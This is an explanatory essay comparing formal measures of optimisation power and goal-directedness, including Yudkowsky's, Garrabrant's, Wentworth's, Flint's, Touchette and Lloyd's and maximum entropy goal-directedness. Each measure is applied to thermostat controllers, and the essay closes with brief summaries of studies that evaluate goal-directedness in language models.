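| Controller B | 6.5 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Controller C | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Controller D | −17.5 | −0.70 | −2.12 | −2.33 |

Each unit fails in some cases. If the owner adds a disaster with a utility of −1,000 to the list of states, the full range becomes 1,000 and A's score falls from 0.30 to 0.0075, even though the disaster never happens with or without the heater. The standard deviation ignores impossible states, but it is zero when the baseline gives a single state probability 1, so the score would require dividing by zero. The largest possible gain is zero when the baseline is already perfect, and it depends on how good a state one is willing to imagine.

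MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the result as moderately strong evidence that any measure satisfying conditions 1 to 6 must fail condition 7. They wanted a quantity related to utility as information is related to probability, but conditions 1 to 6 give expected utility in a different unit. They leave open the possibility that a k that depends more subtly on Q and u would be interesting.

The algebra is sound, but the negative conclusion depends on condition 7, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel don't define formally. The commenter who suggested the standard deviation would presumably be satisfied, having proposed giving up on bits and making the measure linear in utility. The gain in expected utility ranks the four controllers correctly and places C above the unheated room, which Yudkowsky's average doesn't. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggest there may be nothing more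 to find, since utility already measures optimisation directly, whereas probability doesn't directly measure information.

They suggest that future work could look at sequences of steps, because Shannon wanted the information in independent events to add up. The gain divided by the full range already has a similar property, since the scores for successive steps add up to the score for the whole change. Going from 16 to 19 °C scores 0.84, going from 19 to 21 °C scores 0.16, and going from 16 to 21 °C scores 1. The standard deviation does not have this property because it changes with the baseline.

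### Weighting outcomes by their utility

Before they stated these conditions, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried adding utilities to Yudkowsky's formula. His score depends on how much of the baseline's probability lies on outcomes at least as good as the actual one. Theirs depends on how much of the baseline's expected utility comes from those outcomes, with all utilities measured upwards from the worst state w:

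score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ Q(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y at least as good as x ] / [ Σ Q(y)(u(y) − u(w)), over all y ].

In the room, the utilities above the worst state add up to 140, of which 21 °C accounts for 25. Controller A therefore scores log₂(140/25), or 2.49 bits.

Measuring utility from the worst state means that the choice of unit and zero point doesn't affect the score. But the formula doesn't capture the intuition that led to it. The worst state contributes nothing to either sum, so the sum for the second-worst state always equals the total, and that state scores 0. With three states, the middle state therefore scores 0 whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. In the three-state counterexample, the safe action scores 0 bits and the even split scores 0.40, so both measures are wrong in the same way.

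The measure also depends on states that can't occur. Suppose the owner adds "the house has burned down" to the list, with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of 0 with or without a heater.

| | Utility-weighted score (bits) | The same with the impossible fire | Yudkowsky's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 2.49 | 2.99 | 3 |
| Controller B | 0.94 | 1.41 | 1.415 |
| Controller C | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.678 |
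| Controller D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the impossible state gets worse, all the real temperatures become almost equally far above it, so their weights even out and the score approaches Yudkowsky's from below. The score therefore loses the information about utility that the formula was supposed to add. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is right that the score is sensitive to the impossible state, but wrong to describe this as a way to make the score arbitrarily low, on the grounds that almost all the expected utility then comes from avoiding an outcome that was never going to happen.

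One reader proposed measuring utilities from the status quo instead of the worst state. MacDermott pointed out that this means dividing by zero, because the baseline's gains and losses relative to its own average cancel out.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that is not convex-linear. It starts from a measure of how much a controller disturbs the world, regardless of whether the change is good. The amount of optimisation is then the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high as the controller's. Any disturbance beyond that minimum does not count as optimisation.

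Using KL divergence for the disturbance, the measure for a controller that improves on the baseline is

the minimum of D(Q‖P′), over all distributions P′ whose expected utility is at least that of P.

With only two states, success and failure, there is nothing to waste, because the cheapest way to reach a given success rate is to have exactly that rate. Suppose the baseline succeeds with probability 1/8 and a controller raises this to 1/2. The score is

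1/8 × log₂((1/8)/(1/2)) + 7/8 × log₂((7/8)/(1/2)) = −0.25 + 0.706 = 0.456 bits.

The formula puts the baseline first, so the score is the average extra surprise of someone who expects the controller's results but observes the uncontrolled system. If the controller always succeeds, this person considers failure impossible, but the uncontrolled system fails seven times in eight, so the score is infinite.

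Reversing the order gives D(P′‖Q), which averages over what happens with the controller. Earlier sections use this order for the room's divergences, and it gives very different scores at high success rates.

| Success rate | Baseline first, as Garrabrant has it (bits) | Controller first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.456 | 0.596 |
| 0.9 | 2.38 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 5.27 | 2.89 |
| 0.999 | 8.18 | 2.99 |
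| 1 | infinite | 3 |

With the controller first, the score can't exceed the 3 bits that a success carries under the baseline, so it mainly reflects how rare success would otherwise be. With the baseline first, each tenfold cut in the failure rate adds about 2.9 bits without limit, so the score mainly reflects how close the controller comes to eliminating failure. An engineer who has to make a reactor ten times safer might prefer this version. But it gives a heater that never fails an infinite score both in the Arctic cabin and in the tropical house, which is warm enough 90 per cent of the time without it. With the controller first, the heater scores about 10 bits in the cabin and 0.15 bits in the tropical house.

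Since the room has more than two states, most controllers in it waste some of their disturbance. C rules out seven temperatures that the baseline allows, so D(Q‖P) is infinite. But a controller could get the same expected utility, −4, by making mild temperatures somewhat more likely and cold ones less likely, with 21 °C at 21 per cent and 16 °C still at 4 per cent. That would take only 0.20 bits, so C scores 0.20.

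Controller D lowers expected utility below the baseline's, so it needs a separate formula. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the smallest disturbance to the achieved distribution that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's, and give it a minus sign.

| | Garrabrant's measure (bits) | With both divergences reversed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | infinite | 3 |
| Controller B | 1.52 | 0.96 |
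| Controller C | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Controller D | −1.74 | minus infinity |

D's −1.74 comes from a distribution with a 30 per cent chance of 16 °C and a 70 per cent chance of 21 °C, which has the same expected utility as the baseline, −7.5. To someone who expected that distribution, D's constant 16 °C would be a surprise of log₂(1/0.3), or 1.74 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that the combined measure satisfies conditions 1 to 5, but strict monotonicity holds only for controllers that improve on the baseline and fails for those that make things worse. For example, a heater that always produces 17 °C has an expected utility of −16 and scores −1.09 bits. A heater that produces 16 °C on 65 per cent of days and 21 °C on the rest has a slightly lower expected utility, −16.25, but a higher score, −0.38 bits. This happens because the formula for losses starts from the achieved distribution,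 so the score depends on more than expected utility.

They mention an alternative measure for deliberate harm, which is the smallest disturbance of the baseline that would produce a result at least as bad. It depends only on the expected utility, so it avoids this problem, but it assigns D a value of minus infinity. Choosing between the two formulas therefore means deciding whether to treat D as an accident or as a perfect optimiser for cold rooms.

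Giving up convex-linearity also has a drawback. In the earlier case with a baseline success rate of 1/8, a coin flip might decide whether to do nothing or to run a controller that succeeds 7/8 of the time. Doing nothing scores 0 and the controller scores 2.11 bits, for an average of 1.05 bits. But the overall success rate is 1/2, which scores only 0.456 bits. Averaging scores assigned to single outcomes could not produce these numbers. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without the information content of individual messages. This lack matters only to someone who wants the analogy with Shannon's theory to hold.

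### A ratio that needs a natural zero

An older proposal gives up invariance under translation. In 2012, Altair looked for a measure of how strongly a process is optimising at each instant. He wanted it to have the same sign as the change in expected utility, and he wanted a constant positive value to imply exponential growth. He tentatively suggested the rate of change of expected utility divided by its current absolute value. For a comparison with a baseline, the equivalent is

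(expected utility of P − expected utility of Q) / |expected utility of Q|.

For controller A this ratio is 7.5/7.5, or 1. If we add 100 to every utility, which changes none of the owner's preferences, the ratio becomes 7.5/92.5, or 0.08. If we add 7.5 instead, the baseline's expected utility is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

The ratio makes sense when zero is meaningful. A fund that grows from £1,000 to £1,100 has grown by 10 per cent, and there is no reason to add £5,000 to both figures first, since £0 means an empty fund. One defence of the proposal is that every optimisation process has a natural zero because it can't do anything without resources. But preferences among gambles don't reveal where that zero is, and the room's owner has no reason to assign zero utility to any particular temperature.

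*What is optimization power, formally?* calls Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive. It also criticises the whole discussion for ignoring computational complexity, the theory of how much time and memory problems require, although informal talk of optimisation power is largely about computing speed and capacity. The formulas in this section also leave out time and memory. One commenter there recommended measuring regret and comparing only strategies that run within a given time, which does take computation into account.

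### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) links utilities to bits in another way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to common messages and long ones to rare messages, as Morse code does with a single dot for "e" and four symbols for "q". A code designed for a distribution M uses log₂(1/M(x)) bits to describe a state x. Wentworth proposes designing the code for the world one wants instead of the world one expects, and then changing the world until its description is short.

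Any utility function over finitely many states defines such a distribution:

M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all states y.

The average description length under an achieved distribution P is then log₂ Z minus the expected utility of P. Since log₂ Z is the same for every controller, the controller with the highest expected utility always has the shortest average description. In the room, log₂ Z is 1.09.

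| | Expected utility | Average description (bits) | Average description with all utilities doubled (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 0 | 1.09 | 0.59 |
| Controller B | −1 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| Controller C | −4 | 5.09 | 8.59 |
| Baseline | −7.5 | 8.59 | 15.59 |
| Controller D | −25 | 26.09 | 50.59 |

The identity is exact, but it doesn't measure steering. Compared with the unheated room, A shortens the average description by 7.5 bits, which equals its gain in expected utility. Doubling the utilities doubles this saving to 15 bits without changing any of the owner's preferences. Wentworth's bits therefore fail invariance under positive scaling, one of the seven conditions. MacDermott makes the same objection to them, though not in terms of these conditions.

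A commenter on Wentworth's post gave a different reason to doubt that optimising a system means compressing it. In the commenter's example, someone dislikes a random quarter of a world's 2^100 possible states and likes the rest. Describing any state takes 100 bits, and describing one of the liked states takes 99.58, so getting what one wants hardly compresses the world. The missing 0.42 bits reflect how rare the liked states are, and Yudkowsky's formula would give the same figure for a hit if all the states were equally likely. In Wentworth's code, the difference in description length depends instead on how much better the liked states are. If they have utility 1 and the disliked ones 0, every liked state has a description exactly 1 bit shorter than every disliked one, and if the liked states have utility 50, the difference is 50 bits.

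Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked how the identity could hold for someone who always wants more, since a description can't be shorter than zero bits but utility may have no upper limit. Wentworth replied that with infinitely many states, Z can be infinite, so every description becomes infinitely long. One can still compare two states by imposing a limit, subtracting one description length from the other and then letting the limit grow, but this gives only the difference in their utility.

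Wentworth hoped that the identity would explain what a utility function means. The average description length is the entropy of P plus D(P‖M), so maximising expected utility combines making the world more predictable with making it resemble M. If the entropy is fixed, maximising expected utility only means making the world resemble M. He suggests that the entropy is often fixed in thermodynamics, and that we can fix it elsewhere by enlarging the state. For example, suppose someone can decide a matter by a coin flip or a die roll. If we stipulate that both happen and include both results in the state, the entropy is the same whichever one decides the matter.

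If the entropy can change, the goal isn't to make the world match M. A room whose temperature followed M exactly would be at 21 °C less than half the time and would take 1.80 bits to describe on average, compared with 1.09 for A.

The scale of the utilities would matter if it described how a system behaves. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems favour better options without always choosing the best one, as in Levine's method, where the scale determines how strongly they favour them. MacDermott agreed that this was possible, but asked where the scale would come from. A later measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, estimates it from the system's choices.

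## How is a controller's contribution told apart from luck and easy surroundings?

A room can be at 21 °C because its heater works well, because the day is mild, or by chance. Engineering margins give all three cases the same score. A baseline helps only if someone can say what would have happened without the heater. Other ways of assessing the controller's contribution use how the system recovers from disturbances, how much information the controller gathers, or how well a goal predicts its choices.

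### Return after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move into a target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even if disturbed on the way. One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by starting from a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, the program continues from the new number and still reaches the same answer. Billiard balls also come to rest, but moving one changes where they stop, so they have no target set in this sense.

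A system can't pass this test with a single lucky result, because it has to reach the target set from many starting points. The test also separates the two thermostats that counted as good regulators, because the original's basin includes all eight temperatures and the fragile one's basin includes only those from 20 °C up. The bottle cap fails because its basin is no larger than its target set.

Flint measures the strength of an optimising system, which he calls its robustness, by how many kinds of disturbance it survives and how large they can be. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if someone moves it. Adding a robot that also tries to get the ball there leaves the target set unchanged. But if someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, whereas the robot can lift it over. Flint therefore regards the ball with the robot as the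 stronger system, even though the ball ends up in the same place with or without the robot when there is no barrier.

The robot also adds new ways to fail. Flint notes that flipping a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley, which couldn't happen to a ball without a robot. Each system therefore survives a disturbance that defeats the other. Calling one stronger overall requires deciding how much each disturbance matters, which the definition doesn't specify.

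*The ground of optimization* also doesn't try to divide the credit within a system. Someone working to make money needs a liver, but Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. One can still compare the system with and without a part, as with the robot. Another clue is *retargetability*, Flint's term for whether a microscopic change would give the system a different target. A few changes to the robot's memory could send the ball somewhere else, but no comparably small change to the valley would.

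### How small is a small target?

The target set has to be small relative to the basin, or almost any system would qualify. Flint uses this condition to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe tends towards disorder, but nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target set fills almost the whole basin.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure the size of a set or how small is small enough. If we count temperatures, {20, 21, 22} is three-eighths of the room's basin. If we instead weight each temperature by how often an unheated room is at it, the same set is 90 per cent in the tropical house and 0.1 per cent in the Arctic cabin. Measuring size by probability therefore reintroduces the baseline distribution.

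A later formal version avoids the word "small". It uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells in which a live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Given a set C of surroundings and a property P, defined as a set of boards, a pattern of cells is robust if the board ends up with property P whenever the pattern is placed in surroundings from C. Adding surroundings to C or removing boards from P makes the claim stronger, so no cutoff is necessary. However, this comparison doesn't rank two patterns if one works in more surroundings and the other achieves a narrower property.

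Easy surroundings also caused trouble for the formal version. Its creators first counted an empty board as an optimising system, because a few stray live cells soon die out and leave it empty again. They then realised that any finite pattern would qualify too, since stray cells far away die whatever the pattern does. One commenter compared this to a universe in which two planets 20 light years from Earth are about to collide. The collision will happen under a wide range of conditions on Earth, so the universe counts as an optimising system for it, even though nothing on Earth helps cause it. The commenter suggested treating parts of a system as separate if they can't affect each other before the result occurs.

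A review published with *The ground of optimization* also objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system still in its basin after a disturbance will reach the target set by definition. The review's other objection is that a target set, unlike a utility function, has no grades of success. Flint's example of someone making money has the same problem as the example of the runner who always wants to go faster, because, as he notes, a bank balance has no upper limit.

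### The information a controller gathers

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, separate what a controller can do blindly from what it can do by observing the system. *Open-loop* control applies an action without looking at the current state, as a timer does. *Closed-loop* control chooses the action after taking a reading. If X is the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's choice, their bound is

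H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left side is the reduction in entropy with closed-loop control. ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any open-loop action can achieve. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing the controller's choice reduces uncertainty about the initial state. Each bit the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than open-loop control could.

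For example, suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of eight temperatures, 16 to 23 °C in whole degrees, and a unit can warm or cool it by any fixed number of degrees. Without a thermometer, the unit shifts all eight possibilities by the same amount, so the entropy stays at 3 bits. With a crude thermometer that shows only whether the room is below 20 °C, the unit can warm the room by 4 degrees if it is below 20 °C and otherwise do nothing. The room then ends up at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C with equal probability, so the unit has used 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy. With an exact thermometer, it can remove all 3 bits.

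Controllers don't always use their information fully. The three-setting unit in the example of Ashby's law kept the room between 20 and 22 °C. Its choice of setting carries 1.56 bits about the initial temperature, but it reduces the entropy by only 1.44 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* defines a controller's efficiency as its gain over open-loop control divided by the information it gathers. This unit's efficiency is 0.92.

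The proof treats a closed-loop controller as a collection of open-loop ones:

1. After a reading, the controller applies one action to the states that are still possible, just as a blind controller would. This reduces their entropy by at most ΔH_open.
2. Averaged over readings, the final entropy for someone who knows the controller's choice is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open, where H(X|C) is the average uncertainty about the initial state once the choice is known.
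3. Someone who doesn't know the choice is at least as uncertain, so H(X′) can't be lower than this. Since H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information, the bound follows.

The first step works only if ΔH_open is the best reduction from any starting distribution, as the later paper makes explicit. Suppose one action brings any temperature below 20 °C up to 20, and another brings any temperature above 20 °C down to 20. Starting from eight equally likely temperatures, the better blind action removes 1.45 bits. With the crude thermometer, the controller can always choose the right action and remove all 3 bits, which is more than 1.45 plus the thermometer's 1 bit. But if the room were equally likely to be at 16, 17, 18, 19 or 20 °C, the first action would remove 2.32 bits blindly. Using that figure for ΔH_open raises the bound to 3.32 bits, so the controller stays within it.

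A large reduction in entropy can require no information. If it is always 16 °C outside, leaving the windows open long enough brings the room to 16 °C from any temperature and removes 3 bits. In chaotic systems, by contrast, every available action spreads neighbouring states further apart. Control without information therefore increases the uncertainty, and the controller has to gather information just to keep it constant. Touchette and Lloyd simulated such a system at four target points, where small errors grew by between 19 and 73 per cent a step. The controller came close to the theoretical limit when its readings were rounded to a grid, but did clearly worse when they contained random noise.

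Like Conant and Ashby's criterion, this measure doesn't depend on goodness. Controllers A, C and D each remove 3 bits relative to the uniform baseline, and B removes 2. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, but regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions results similar to theirs for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, which include the room's squared distance from 21 °C.

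The split between blind action and information also depends on what counts as one action. If "set the thermostat to 21 °C" is a single action, someone can do it without looking at the temperature, so all 3 bits count as open-loop. If each burst of heat is a separate action, the thermostat's readings count as information.

### Choices that a goal would predict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, takes as given a decision, a utility function and a model of what each choice would lead to. It has three steps:

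1. For each level of expected utility that the system could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these policies choose option a with a probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the option's expected utility. When β is zero, all options are equally likely. Larger values favour good options more strongly, and negative values favour bad ones.
2. Choose the β whose policy best predicts what the system actually does.
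3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the system's choices, and subtract the logarithm for a uniform prediction.

With n options, the score is

max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a)] − log₂(1/n),

where π_β is the policy for that β and the average is over the system's own choices.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best policy in the family also does so 80 per cent of the time. It assigns the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.72 bits, compared with −1 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits (0.19 in the natural logarithms the paper uses). A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit.

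For the room, we can use the thermostat with eight settings, one for each temperature. The table also gives the score for a utility function that is 1 for temperatures in {20, 21, 22} and 0 for the others.

| | Entropy removed (bits) | Goal-directedness, squared distance (bits) | Goal-directedness, target set only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 3 | 3 | 1.415 |
| Controller B | 2 | 0.96 | 1.415 |
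| Controller C | 3 | 0.16 | 0.678 |
| Controller D | 3 | 3 | 0.678 |

The last column equals the KL divergence between success rates, because knowing a two-valued utility helps predict only how often the system hits the target set, not which temperature it chooses. With the graded utility, A scores much higher than B, and C scores low because knowing that the goal is 21 °C hardly helps predict that C always chooses 19 °C.

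D scores as highly as A because always making the worst choice is just as predictable as always making the best. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative when a system does worse than random choice, which would put D at −3. But the score would still be the same whether someone chooses 16 °C every day or the dial has jammed there.

They prove several properties:

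- Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score.
- Uniformly random choices score 0, and a system that always takes the only best option gets the maximum, log₂ n for each decision with n options.
- A system scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect. In a house that stays at 21 °C whatever the heater does, the heater gets no credit.
- If a decision affects one variable only through another, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the variable in between. If a heater affects its owner's comfort only through the temperature, for example, it scores at least as highly for temperature as for comfort.

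The maximum score depends on the number of options, not on how good the best one is. Choosing between the critic's two buttons, one for the best possible world and one for a taco, scores at most 1 bit. The score also depends on which options are counted. If the thermostat's dial had eight extra positions that all gave 16 °C, A's score would rise from 3 bits to 4, even though A did the same thing.

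Luck can inflate an estimate from a few observations. Fitting β to the same runs used for the average biases the estimate upward, although MacDermott and colleagues say that averaging over observed runs gives an unbiased estimate. Someone who turns the dial at random has a true score of 0. If an observer sees only one day's setting and it happens to be 21 °C, the estimate is 3 bits. No estimate can be negative, so other estimates can't offset this error. The bias shrinks as the observer sees more days.

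### When nobody knows the goal

If the utility function is unknown, one can try every function in some class and keep the highest score. This brings back the problem of fitted goals. For example, C scores 3 bits with a utility that peaks at 19 °C. MacDermott and colleagues limit the problem by considering only utilities over chosen variables, such as temperature, and excluding the system's own actions.

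That helps when the weather varies, but not when each setting always gives the same temperature. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and on any day the heater can produce any of the eight temperatures. A heater that produces 19 °C in both kinds of weather still scores 3 bits. One that produces 19 °C on cold days and 22 °C on mild days scores only 2, because the best single preference over temperatures must rank the two equally.

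The paper tests both versions of the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach a goal in the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30 per cent chance of blowing it one square further up than it intended. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. One experiment made the goal easier to reach by extending it from one square to as many as four along the top row and the right-hand column, and scored the best policy for each version. The scores are in natural-logarithm units, each worth 1.44 bits.

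| Length of goal region (squares) | Score for the true goal | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true goal falls as the task gets easier, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. But after falling at first, the score rises again at four squares. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its path better than the true one. For the one-square goal, this score is lower than the score for the true goal, though it should be at least as high if the class of utility functions includes that goal. This is probably because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best utility function, so it gives only a lower bound.

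In the other experiment, the agent usually took the best action but acted at random a fixed fraction of the time. The best policy scored 37.8 for the true goal, but the score fell to 2.4 with 10 per cent random actions and to 0.2 with 50 per cent. The fall to 2.4 is steep for an agent that acts well most of the time, probably because serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones under the measure's model, whereas this agent's random actions are as likely to take it towards the cliff as in any other direction.

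The method also needs a way to try out different policies, and may take too much computation in large environments. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as evidence about the chosen variables, and warn that a low score doesn't rule out a goal involving an unmeasured variable.

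### Inability, indifference and hidden goals

C may stop at 19 °C because its heater is too weak to go further. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse a lack of ability with a lack of effort. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance).

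If performance is expected utility and all four controllers could reach 21 °C, the score is the gain over the baseline divided by the largest possible gain, as before. C then scores 0.47. If C's heater can't warm the room above 19 °C, C scores 1 because it does as well as its heater allows.

The difficulty is finding out what a system can do. Everitt and colleagues asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height, and estimated their ability from a separate task that only required measuring a block. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or earlier, did worse than their measuring ability allowed, often because they took too few measurements. Underestimating a system's ability can push its score above 1.

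Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. They object that random and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable. But maximum entropy goal-directedness is 0 in both cases, because all choices have the same expected utility, and 0 seems the right score for a mouse whose choices make no difference.

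Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that wants cheese and one that wants this particular piece of cheese may behave identically. Likewise, controller A scores 3 bits whether the utility is minus the squared distance from 21 °C, minus the plain distance, or 1 at exactly 21 °C and 0 elsewhere, so we can't tell from its score which of these goals it has. They also describe two mice racing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Analysing this requires game theory, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

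Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with evidence from inside the system. They had a language model move through a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, so its success rate alone would reveal almost nothing unusual. But it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

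Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Such evidence could help show whether a system is pursuing its goal but is mistaken about its position, or isn't pursuing the goal at all.

### A robot with almost nothing to do

The measures of Flint, Touchette and Lloyd, and MacDermott and colleagues give different results for the robot in the valley. Suppose the ball starts each day at one of eight equally likely places on the slope, and on one day in a hundred there is a barrier below all of them. The robot can either carry the ball to the bottom or wait, and it carries the ball only when there is a barrier.

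Flint considers the system stronger with the robot because the robot can deal with barriers, regardless of how often they appear. Measured by entropy, the robot adds very little. The entropy of the ball's position falls from 3 bits to 0.08 without the robot, and to 0 with it. The robot doesn't need information to achieve this, because carrying the ball every day would work just as well. If the utility is 1 when the ball reaches the bottom and 0 otherwise, the robot's goal-directedness is 0.01 bits, because its choice makes no difference on the 99 days out of 100 without a barrier and contributes 1 bit on the other.

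If there were a barrier every second day, the robot would remove 1 bit of entropy and have a goal-directedness of 0.5 bits, but the range of disturbances it can handle would stay the same. None of these measures includes the cost of a stranded ball, which someone deciding whether to buy the robot also needs to know. With a barrier on one day in a hundred, the robot saves an average of £100 a day if a stranded ball costs £10,000, and a penny a day if it costs £1.
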